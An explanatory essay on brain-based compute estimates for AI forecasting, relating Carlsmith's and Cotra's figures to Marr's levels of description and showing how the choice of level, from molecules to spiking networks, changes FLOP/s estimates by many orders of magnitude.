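# Marr's Levels and Brain-Based Compute Estimates: The Problem of Specifying the Brain's Task

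## Why forecasters estimate the brain's computing power

A brain-based compute estimate uses facts about the human brain to estimate how much computing power is sufficient to perform the tasks a brain performs. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want this number because the brain is their only working example of a system that does the whole range of things people do, from writing software to getting around an unfamiliar kitchen. The amount of computation the brain does is evidently enough for those tasks. The speeds and prices of computers are public and have followed fairly steady trends for decades, so forecasters can compare a figure for the brain with them.

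The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts of this kind, projecting the year in which growing computer power would reach their estimates of the brain's. The basic objection is that hardware needs software, and the right software might be very hard to create. Joseph Carlsmith discusses this early in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised the problem and offered further arguments to address it. Machine learning has since led to a more precise version of the objection, but stating that version requires a unit of computation.

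### What FLOP/s counts, and what it leaves out

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the rate at which it is done. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the two as a stock and a flow. A petaFLOP is 1e15 FLOP, where 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Each extra zero is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s for a day, which is 86,400 seconds, performs 86,400 petaFLOP, or about 8.6e19 FLOP. Writers use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" sometimes for the amount and sometimes for the rate, so readers have to check which one a given figure refers to.

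Besides arithmetic, a computer needs memory and enough bandwidth to move information to where the arithmetic happens. Without these, the arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

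Carlsmith deals with this by assuming an idealised machine with adequate, but not absurd, amounts of memory and bandwidth. (With unlimited memory, a machine could look up a stored answer to every possible input and do almost no arithmetic.) Because an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s covers only one of several requirements, a particular machine with that rating would not necessarily match a brain.

### Running a system and training it

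The sharper form of the software objection is that creating an AI system and running it take very different amounts of computation. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 account for lay readers, explains training with the example of photographs of cats and dogs. A neural network starts in a random state. It receives perhaps a million labelled pictures, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make a right answer more likely next time. Running the finished network means showing it one new picture.

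Training a system can take far more compute than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify an image, but its training took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played roughly 5 million games in training. A forecaster who knows only how much compute it would take to run a brain-like system therefore knows rather little about when anyone could build one.

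Training a system involves running it over and over, so the computation needed to train it depends on the computation needed to run it. More recent forecasts therefore use the brain's FLOP/s to estimate training computation. The most influential is a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith also worked. She asked in what year a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from May 2022, describes her six ways of answering, which she called anchors. Five use the human brain's FLOP/s as an input, and the sixth adds up the computation in all nervous systems over evolutionary history.

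The simplest anchor treats growing up as a training run. Thirty-two years is about 1e9 seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 1e24 FLOP by adulthood. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes the same figure for lifetime learning to Cotra. Epoch AI's explainer gives a much higher figure, about 1e27 FLOP, for the training run that this anchor implies.

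Cotra put 65% of her weight on three anchors that use the brain estimate differently. In these anchors, the brain's FLOP/s sets how much arithmetic the model does to process one human second's worth of data. That sets how many adjustable parameters the model has, which helps determine how much data it must train on. The three anchors centre on values from about 1e32 to 1e37 FLOP. An error in the brain estimate affects the result twice, because a higher estimate raises both the compute needed for each second of data and the number of seconds needed.

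Cotra's median date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, judges it about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to one parameter, the rate at which better algorithms make training more efficient. She had assumed about 30% a year, but later data suggested about 200%. The error is therefore weak evidence for or against her estimate of the brain's computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a separate criticism, that biological anchors may not capture the computation that matters for intelligence. Better data on algorithms would not answer this criticism, because it concerns what the brain is doing.

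### Neurons, synapses and the path from the eye

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives signals mostly through branching extensions called dendrites. If the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to synapses, its junctions with other cells. The human brain has somewhere between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists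 mean by learning in the brain. Neurons also exchange signals in other ways, including through gases, slower chemical messengers and direct electrical contacts.

Vision is the brain function that comes up most often in these estimates. Light falls on the retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye that does the first stage of processing. As Carlsmith describes in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the retina sends its output as spikes along the optic nerve, a bundle of roughly a million axons. The signals pass through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. From V1, a chain of further areas called the ventral stream leads forward to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neuroscientists associate this stream with recognising objects.

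### Carlsmith's question and his answer

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) commissioned its work on the brain because it wanted to know when AI systems might do what people do. Carlsmith looked for a number F such that the brain gives evidence that a computer with F FLOP/s could perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, as well as an average referee would. He does not ask whether the computer would be conscious or work in anything like the brain's way. He grants that defining tasks precisely can be arduous, but he assumes that someone could do it and does not attempt it himself.

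He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's biological parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
- The functional method finds a portion of the brain whose work an artificial system can already approximate, and scales up from that system's FLOP/s to the whole brain.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy use, about 20 watts, and from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information, and tries to derive a ceiling.
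- The communication method uses the rate at which the brain moves information around as evidence of how much computing it does.

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic method and treats the functional estimates, which are based on the retina and the visual cortex, as weaker evidence. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit method's estimate, but that estimate is not a strict upper bound because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's. He mentions the communication method mostly to encourage others to work on it.

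Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities reflect his own judgment, and the two numbers differ by a factor of a million. He warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and that his way of finding them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He also found that they agreed on how little is known about the brain. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, had not been fully simulated by 2020. Researchers had had a map of its neural connections since 1986, but no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported progress, with models built on that map reproducing specific behaviours,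 but these models were still far from reproducing everything the worm does.

If the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle to human-level AI some time ago. A single V100, a graphics chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, could do about 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4e17. Carlsmith was careful not to conclude that human-level AI was near, since someone must train such a system before a fast enough machine can run it.

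### Enough is not the same as the least

Carlsmith compares the 1e15 estimate to a count of the bricks in a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You know of only one such bridge. If it is made of brick and you count 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need half as many. Studying the old bridge doesn't give you a theory of how efficient bridges can be.

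The brain evolved under limits on volume, energy and the speed of its components, and evolution could never start over, so there may well be ways to do the same work with less computing power. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but if it is right, facts about the brain are evidence about the minimum computing power those tasks require.

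An estimate of how much compute would suffice to match the brain's task performance can easily be mistaken for an estimate of the minimum required. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, starts from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 3e22 FLOP a year. It raises this by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and uses the result as the minimum compute needed to run the hardest tasks. That may be a sensible guess about machines, and the model allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way, but Carlsmith's evidence about how much compute is sufficient does not establish a minimum.

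The comparison gets harder if the old bridge is steel. Carlsmith thinks the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to it is ill-posed until someone says what they want to know. They could want enough bricks to copy every girder and rivet, to carry the load along the same lines, or only to get the same carts across the river, and there is no reason to expect the three numbers to be the same.

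A brain's FLOP can't be observed directly, so anyone estimating them has to decide which events in the brain count as operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites estimates from 1e15 to 1e17 operations per second, and attributes this hundredfold spread to a question that has "no canonical answer". The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system like the brain: its physical parts, the procedure they carry out, and the task that the procedure accomplishes. A forecaster has to choose the level at which to count the brain's work.

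## Marr's three levels of description

David Marr first tried to explain the brain from its cells upward. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure involved in learning movements, in which each of 15 million large neurons could learn over 200 patterns of input. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) explains that the theory disappointed him because, even if it was correct, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. Recordings from single cells had the same limitation. Physiologists had found neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) that seemed to detect hands, but this did not enable anyone to write a program that could do the same.

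Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT and came to think that neuroscience lacked an analysis of the problem that vision solves, stated without reference to neurons or programs. He developed this idea with the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, and their scheme originally had four levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) lists them as the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms an algorithm uses, and the hardware. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), a working paper from the same year, gives adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors, neurons and synapses as examples of hardware. Marr died in November 1980 (Poggio, 1981, *Marr's Approach to Vision*). His book *Vision* came out two years later, without the separate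 level for mechanisms.

Poggio later traced the scheme to his earlier work on the fly's visual system, which had distinguished three levels: cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The change matters because someone could have a complete record of what a fly does and still not know what problem its visual system solves.

### The cash register

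Marr introduces the three levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the device does and why. What it does is addition, which takes a pair of numbers to a single number, so that 3 and 4 give 7. This is true whether someone writes the numbers in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. To explain why the register adds prices instead of, say, multiplying them, Marr lists the rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow:

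- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase does not change its price.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr slightly overstates the case when he calls it a theorem that these rules define addition. A register that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root of the sum would satisfy all four rules, yet it would charge about $1.26 for two $1 items. Adding a rule that two identical items cost twice as much as one would exclude this register. It is easy to write an incomplete specification, even for a cash register.

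The algorithmic level describes how the device gets from input to output. It specifies a representation, which is the system of symbols for the inputs and outputs, and an algorithm, which is the steps that turn one into the other. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each representation makes some information explicit and other information harder to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but hard to recognize in binary, while the reverse is true for powers of two. The representation also affects how hard a task is. Multiplication, for example, is harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic numerals. Cash registers usually use Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, then carry. The same representation often allows several algorithms. One may be much more efficient than another, or slightly less efficient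 but more tolerant of small errors in the data.

The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the cash register, which carries them out with wires and transistors. Marr also gives the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that runs a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

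Some algorithms suit some materials better than others. In a conventional computer, the number of connections is comparable to the number of gates, the elementary switching circuits. Marr estimates that the brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells. Connections are easy to make in biological tissue because nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions. Having so many connections favours algorithms that do many things at once.

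### What a system computes, and why

Many accounts of the computational level include the "what" but omit the "why". *Vision* requires both, though *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* treats specifying the input–output function as the minimum. In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010), the philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the "why" has its own explanatory role. In this account, it explains why a function is appropriate for a given visual task by showing that the relations between the cells resemble the relations between the things those cells represent.

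Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate this with a brainstem circuit that helps control the eyes. The circuit receives signals about how fast the eye should move and sends out signals about where it should point. The "what" is integration, which means adding up velocity over time. The "why" is that the eye's velocity, added up over time, gives its change in position. For example, an eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second ends up 10 degrees from where it began. A circuit that multiplied or factorised its inputs would send the eye to the wrong place. Researchers also used this relationship between velocity and position to discover the circuit's function. Their recordings showed velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, so they inferred that the circuit integrates.

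Knowing why the circuit computes what it does also helps to separate its task from incidental features of the hardware. Suppose the circuit's output drifted a little after each eye movement. A table of inputs and outputs would include the drift as part of the function. Someone who knew that the circuit's job was to track the eye's position would call the drift an error and would not use computing power to reproduce it.

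Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish Marr's levels of analysis, which are different ways of explaining the same thing, from levels of organisation, on which a whole sits above its parts. Marr's levels are easy to confuse with levels of size, but a single neuron can have a computational description, and an implementational description can cover the whole brain.

Marr illustrates this with the retina. In a late chapter of *Vision* (1982), written as a conversation with an imagined critic, he compares a formula that blurs an image slightly and then detects changes in its brightness, a slice of retina that he believed does roughly this, and a silicon chip that does it at television speed. At the computational level all three are similar. Marr grants that the retina does a great deal more, such as converting light into nerve signals and coping with an enormous range of brightness, but he accepts the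 formula as an adequate description because he is interested in information processing. A retinal physiologist would want to know exactly how the cells compute it, and a chemist who studies light receptors might think the formula had nothing to do with the retina.

### One function, many operation counts

An operation count depends on the algorithm and the representation it uses. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers is one function, because every pair of numbers has exactly one product. The algorithm taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 single-digit multiplications, plus many additions.

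A method named after the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba needs far fewer. Take 47 × 63. The school method uses four products: 4 × 6, 4 × 3, 7 × 6 and 7 × 3. The two in the middle matter only through their sum, 54, which goes in the tens column. Karatsuba's method finds that sum with one multiplication instead of two, because

(4 × 3) + (7 × 6) = (4 × 6) + (7 × 3) − (4 − 7) × (6 − 3) = 24 + 21 + 9 = 54.

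The method needs the products 24 and 21 anyway, so it takes three multiplications instead of four. The answer is 2,400 + 540 + 21 = 2,961.

The same trick works on blocks of digits. Cutting each 1,024-digit number in half turns the problem into three multiplications of 512-digit numbers, where the school method would need four. Each of those splits into three multiplications of 256-digit numbers, and so on. After ten halvings the blocks are single digits, and the total is 3^10 = 59,049 multiplications, about an eighteenth of the school method's 4^10. This count leaves out the extra additions and subtractions that Karatsuba's method uses.

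Changing the representation changes the count again. A processor that can multiply two eight-digit numbers in one step can treat each long number as 128 blocks. The school method then needs 16,384 multiplications (128 × 128), and Karatsuba's method needs 2,187 (3^7).

Someone who didn't know what the processor was doing could reproduce its output by simulating its transistors. Suppose, for illustration, that the circuit for multiplying two single digits has 1,000 transistors, the simulation updates each one 100 times per multiplication, and each update takes 10 FLOP. Simulating one single-digit multiplication then takes a million FLOP.

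| What is counted | School method | Karatsuba's method |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications of single digits | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |
| Multiplications of eight-digit blocks | 16,384 | 2,187 |
| FLOP to simulate the transistors (assumed figures) | about 1e12 | about 6e10 |

Every entry in the table is an amount of computation for the same function, so the function alone can't determine which entry to use. At most, it sets a minimum. Any method that always gets the right answer has to take account of all 2,048 input digits, since changing one of them generally changes the product. This bound is weak, and a better one is hard to find. Mathematicians have methods that need fewer steps than Karatsuba's on long enough numbers, and nobody has proved how few steps multiplication requires. The minimum also depends on how much memory is allowed, since stored answers can replace arithmetic. It is unknown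 even for multiplication, which has an exact definition, so it is unlikely to be known for refereeing a scientific paper.

Marr's working paper gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies and can be computed by several algorithms that use different operations. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical method. The digital method takes a definite number of arithmetic steps, but the optical one has no such steps to count, so any FLOP figure for it has to come from a digital computer doing the same job. Forecasters who want a FLOP figure for the brain face the same problem.

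### Pillow's criticisms and Lengyel's defence

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow used to teach Marr's levels in summer courses and describe his own research in their terms, but he has since turned against them. In September 2019 he debated Máté Lengyel, a computational neuroscientist, at a Cambridge symposium on Marr's legacy, and the two later published their sides in the *Journal of Physiology*. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) objects that Marr favours the computational level over the other two. Marr's writing supports this objection. His working paper calls the computational level the most neglected and "also the most important", and *Vision* compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone.

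Pillow's larger complaint is that starting from a theory of the task works for easy problems and has failed on hard ones. His example of success is locating a sound. Sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could work out the direction by passing signals from the two ears through delay lines. Experimental evidence for such circuits came much later. Recognising objects is a hard problem, and Pillow thinks it is difficult even to describe meaningfully what the brain has to compute. Marr's own theory of vision built up a series of intermediate descriptions of a scene. Pillow calls these dead ends for computer vision, and systems that learn from large datasets have overtaken them. Neuroscientists have also made basic discoveries that no theory of the task had predicted, such as hippocampal replay, in which cells repeat earlier patterns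 of activity.

This is mainly a criticism of a research strategy. A function and an algorithm for computing it would still be different things, as in the multiplication example, even if Marr were wrong about how vision works and wrong to start with theory. But the criticism matters to anyone who hopes to estimate the brain's computing power from a statement of its tasks, because nobody has a good statement of the task in Pillow's hard cases.

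Lengyel's companion article, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024), explains why he still finds the framework valuable decades after *Vision*. Mueller and Palmer's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* describes his position as pluralistic, building on Marr's insight and extending it to contemporary computational neuroscience. If that is a fair summary, Lengyel and Pillow disagree less than their titles suggest. Pillow objects to treating the levels as the default framework for all of neuroscience, but he does not want to discard them altogether.

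Pillow also finds the number three arbitrary. Poggio later proposed seven levels, including learning and evolution, and the philosopher Corey Maley has argued that an analogue system has only two, because its algorithm and implementation form a single level. Pillow's example is the recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose output feeds back into it, which neuroscientists often use to model brain circuits. He thinks one could plausibly place it at any of Marr's levels, depending on how one frames the problem. *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning* adds that Marr's scheme puts all of neuroscience on one level, although neuroscientists study everything from molecules to behaviour.

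This last objection is the most useful one for compute estimates. A forecaster who counts at the implementational level must still choose whether to count synapses, membrane channels or individual molecules, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. The distinctions between task, procedure and parts are still useful, but they leave choices to make within each level.

### Love's case for the algorithmic level

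The psychologist Bradley Love thinks that research should begin at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three. *Thirty years after Marr's Vision* describes this level as under pressure from some neuroscientists, who try to explain behaviour directly from the brain's physical workings, and from some psychologists, who try to explain it purely as the best response to a problem. Love (2015) argues in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* that neither approach can succeed alone.

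Love argues against working from physical data alone by imagining a scanner that could record the state of every neuron at every moment. A teacher could not work out from the recordings how to present material to students, nor could a doctor work out how to treat depression. Researchers would still need a theory of what the neurons were doing.

Love has almost the reverse complaint about the computational level, where he thinks theories that treat behaviour as optimal are too easy to rescue. When people do not behave as predicted, the theorist can revise the assumptions about the environment or about what people are trying to achieve until the behaviour counts as optimal again. One popular repair is to say that people approximate the best solution as well as their limited capacity allows. Love replies that people fall short of the optimum for many other reasons, and that in some learning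 and decision tasks more capacity makes performance worse.

Theories at the algorithmic level also have a weakness, as Love acknowledges, because many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. His best example is a dispute about how people learn categories. In prototype models, people store something like an average member of each category and compare new items with it, whereas in exemplar models they store the individual examples and compare new items with those. Both kinds of model fit people's choices very well in a classic laboratory task, and psychologists argued for decades about which was right.

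In 2013, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love tried to settle the matter with brain scans. They measured how well people's brain activity predicted the changes in each model's internal state during the task. The brain data were more consistent with the exemplar model, which shows that physical evidence can distinguish between algorithms when behavioural evidence cannot. The result does not prove that the brain runs the exemplar model, because the method only compares the candidates it is given and assumes that the right algorithm will correspond in some discernible way to brain activity.

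Algorithms that produce the same behaviour can also require different amounts of computation. In the simplest versions of the two models, a person who has seen a hundred examples from two categories would classify a new item with a hundred comparisons if they used exemplars and two if they used prototypes. A forecaster could not tell from people's choices alone which number to use.

Love concludes that his methods blur Marr's distinctions, and he says one could decide that the levels have outlived their usefulness. The category experiment seems to support keeping the levels, because interpreting it requires distinguishing between what people choose, the procedures that could produce those choices, and the brain activity that favours one procedure over another. Love still sees some value in the levels because they make researchers aware of what their work is meant to contribute and which data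 bear on it.

### Whether one level can be studied alone

Pillow's remaining criticism is that the levels can be studied separately in digital computers but may not be separable in brains. A computer science course can define the problem of sorting a list, then compare several algorithms, and cover the hardware at another time. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who pointed out that this separation makes no sense to someone who believes that "the connection is the computation". In a trained neural network, the arrangement of the connections and the rule for adjusting them often determine what the network can compute.

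Marr thought the levels were less independent than his reputation suggests. He called them "coupled, but only loosely", and in an imagined conversation he answers "Not really" when a critic asks whether they are really independent. He says the computational theory is fairly independent of the other levels because the task alone determines it, while the algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware.

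His work on depth perception supports the first half of this. The two eyes see slightly different images, and the brain can work out how far away things are by matching each point in one image with the right point in the other. Marr and Poggio based their computational theory on two facts about the physical world: a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth. Experiments on human perception showed that people don't use their first matching algorithm, from 1976. They replaced the algorithm in 1979 but kept the computational theory.

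In another of Marr's examples, the hardware may have changed the task. The computer scientist Berthold Horn worked out equations that relate the shading in an image to the shape of the surface. A computer can solve them in simple cases, but Marr suspected that networks of neurons could not easily do so. People are rather bad at judging shape from shading, and he thought they might use a "poor man's version" of the theory, based on crude assumptions that are often false. If he was right, an estimate of the compute needed to solve Horn's equations would be for a task that the brain does not perform. Marr still thought the equations were useful background for discovering what people do instead.

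The levels are independent enough for some purposes. An accountant can check a cash register's totals without opening it, and an engineer can test its wiring without knowing why shops add prices. It is harder to estimate from one level how much computation would be needed to replace the register. Knowing that the register adds isn't enough, because the amount depends on the algorithm. The register's own algorithm would give a figure, but we also need to know the task to tell whether an algorithm that uses less computation would do as well.

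A researcher can simulate the wiring without knowing the task or the algorithm, but then has no principled way to decide how much detail to include. The voltage in a wire varies continuously, so a cautious simulation would track it to many decimal places. Someone who knows that the circuit handles digits can safely record each voltage as just high or low. Similarly, a model of a synapse might need a single number or a detailed account of its chemistry, depending on what the synapse contributes to the brain's task.

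## How the estimate changes with the level counted

Modelling each synapse's chemistry instead of reducing it to a single number can raise an estimate of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford list eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated. Emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a software model that reproduces its inner workings as well as its behaviour. The levels range from a model that includes only high-level representations of information, as early AI programs did, to one that includes quantum interactions in and between molecules.

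### From single molecules to groups of neurons

Carlsmith quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of a human brain's computing power at several of these levels, as does AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule | 1e43 |
| Protein complexes | How proteins join into larger structures | 1e27 |
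| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell | 1e25 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 1e22 |
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 1e18 |
| Network populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 1e15 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 28 orders of magnitude. Most of that range lies within Marr's implementational level, so deciding to count the brain's hardware hardly narrows the estimate. The individual figures are also very rough. Carlsmith points out that the 1e18 for a spiking network doesn't fit the method behind the rest of the table. With 1e15 synapses, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, the figure should be 1e19. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated about 4e29 FLOP/s for a real-time molecular simulation of the brain,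 more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the table's figure for single molecules.

The choice of level greatly affects forecast dates. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level. AI Impacts reports that their projection for supercomputers gave 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for the metabolome. Their projection for commodity computers gave dates from 2042 to 2087.

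A modeller wants the level that takes the least compute and still works. Which levels work depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a computer, small changes in current do not affect the logic, so an emulator only needs to track the bits. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so predicting their large movements requires simulating the small ones. In the brain, a separation might occur at the synapse, if a simple rule for how a synapse affects signals could replace its detailed chemistry. It might also occur lower down, where chemical concentrations could replace individual molecules. If there is no separation at any level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

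Nobody has established where the separation lies. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to expect it somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome, a range of seven orders of magnitude, though they were not a random sample of neuroscientists. A later Future of Humanity Institute forecasting model draws the required level at random from around electrophysiology, with a variance of one level. Moving from electrophysiology to the next more detailed level multiplies the compute requirement by 1,000, and moving to the next less detailed level divides it by 10,000.

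These estimates are for reproducing a brain's internal dynamics. A forecaster who only needs a machine to do the same tasks can try much simpler models.

### One operation for each spike at a synapse

The most common estimates count the spikes that arrive at synapses. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a simple version in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019). The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons with roughly 1e3 synapses each, and each neuron fires about 10 times a second:

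1e11 × 1e3 × 10 = 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

If a neuron just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the brain performs about 1e15 multiplications per second. Kording considered this a manageable amount of computing.

Carlsmith thinks a firing rate of 10 per second is probably too high, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, this gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

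The next step is to decide how much arithmetic each spike requires. Carlsmith's low estimate is a single FLOP. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a program can add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage without multiplying. This addition can be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32 bits. Published estimates of the precision of synapses and membrane voltages are mostly below 7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

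A real synapse is more complicated, because a spike opens channels that close gradually and whose effect on the voltage changes over time. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP per spike, which leaves room for other complications and brings the total to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning, although he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

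The estimate depends on a theory of what the brain's physical parts do, as well as on a count of them. Someone can allow one addition per spike only if they believe that a synapse's weight is all that matters about it, which in Marr's terms is a claim about the algorithm. Someone who believed that the synapse's internal chemistry also contributed to the computation would get a much larger figure from the same number of synapses.

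Carlsmith also counts arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, often every millisecond. Even at one FLOP per update, updating the same synapses every millisecond takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. This raises the estimate by three or four orders of magnitude without adding any biological detail.

The neuron must also decide when to fire. The brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, so this might seem too cheap to matter, but a program may have to recalculate a neuron's state many times between spikes. Carlsmith compares three models of that calculation:

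- A rectified linear unit, the simple element of many artificial networks, passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, 1e11 of them need 1e13 FLOP/s.
- Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to describe the flow of ions through the membrane. It takes about 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

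Carlsmith guesses that Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would be more than enough. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Paul Christiano suggested that a program could reduce the compute further by collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then working out all its spikes for that period at once. A neuron's spikes may affect its later inputs, but only after they have had time to travel, so the program could wait at least that long.

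Besides neurons and synapses, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) may process information, and some chemicals spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells. Carlsmith thinks including these signals would not change the total much, since most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Kording estimated that glia would double the requirement, but considered this negligible compared with the other errors. Carlsmith's overall range for the mechanistic method is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

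### What one neuron might compute

Kording's high estimate begins with the same 1e15 but treats the neuron as a far more complicated device. He told Open Philanthropy that a neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer neural network that trains itself internally by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection in an artificial network. This would require a further factor of about 1e5:

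1e15 × 1e5 = 1e20 multiplications per second.

One of Kording's reasons concerns ion channels, the pores in the membrane that let charged particles through. If the brain can signal to a synapse how it should change to make the neuron fire more usefully, it could send the same signal to the ion channels without using more resources. He therefore suspects that the brain adjusts both. Neurons have considerably more ion channels than synapses, and the channels affect how synapses interact. He admits that the argument is non-standard, and current techniques measure such changes very poorly.

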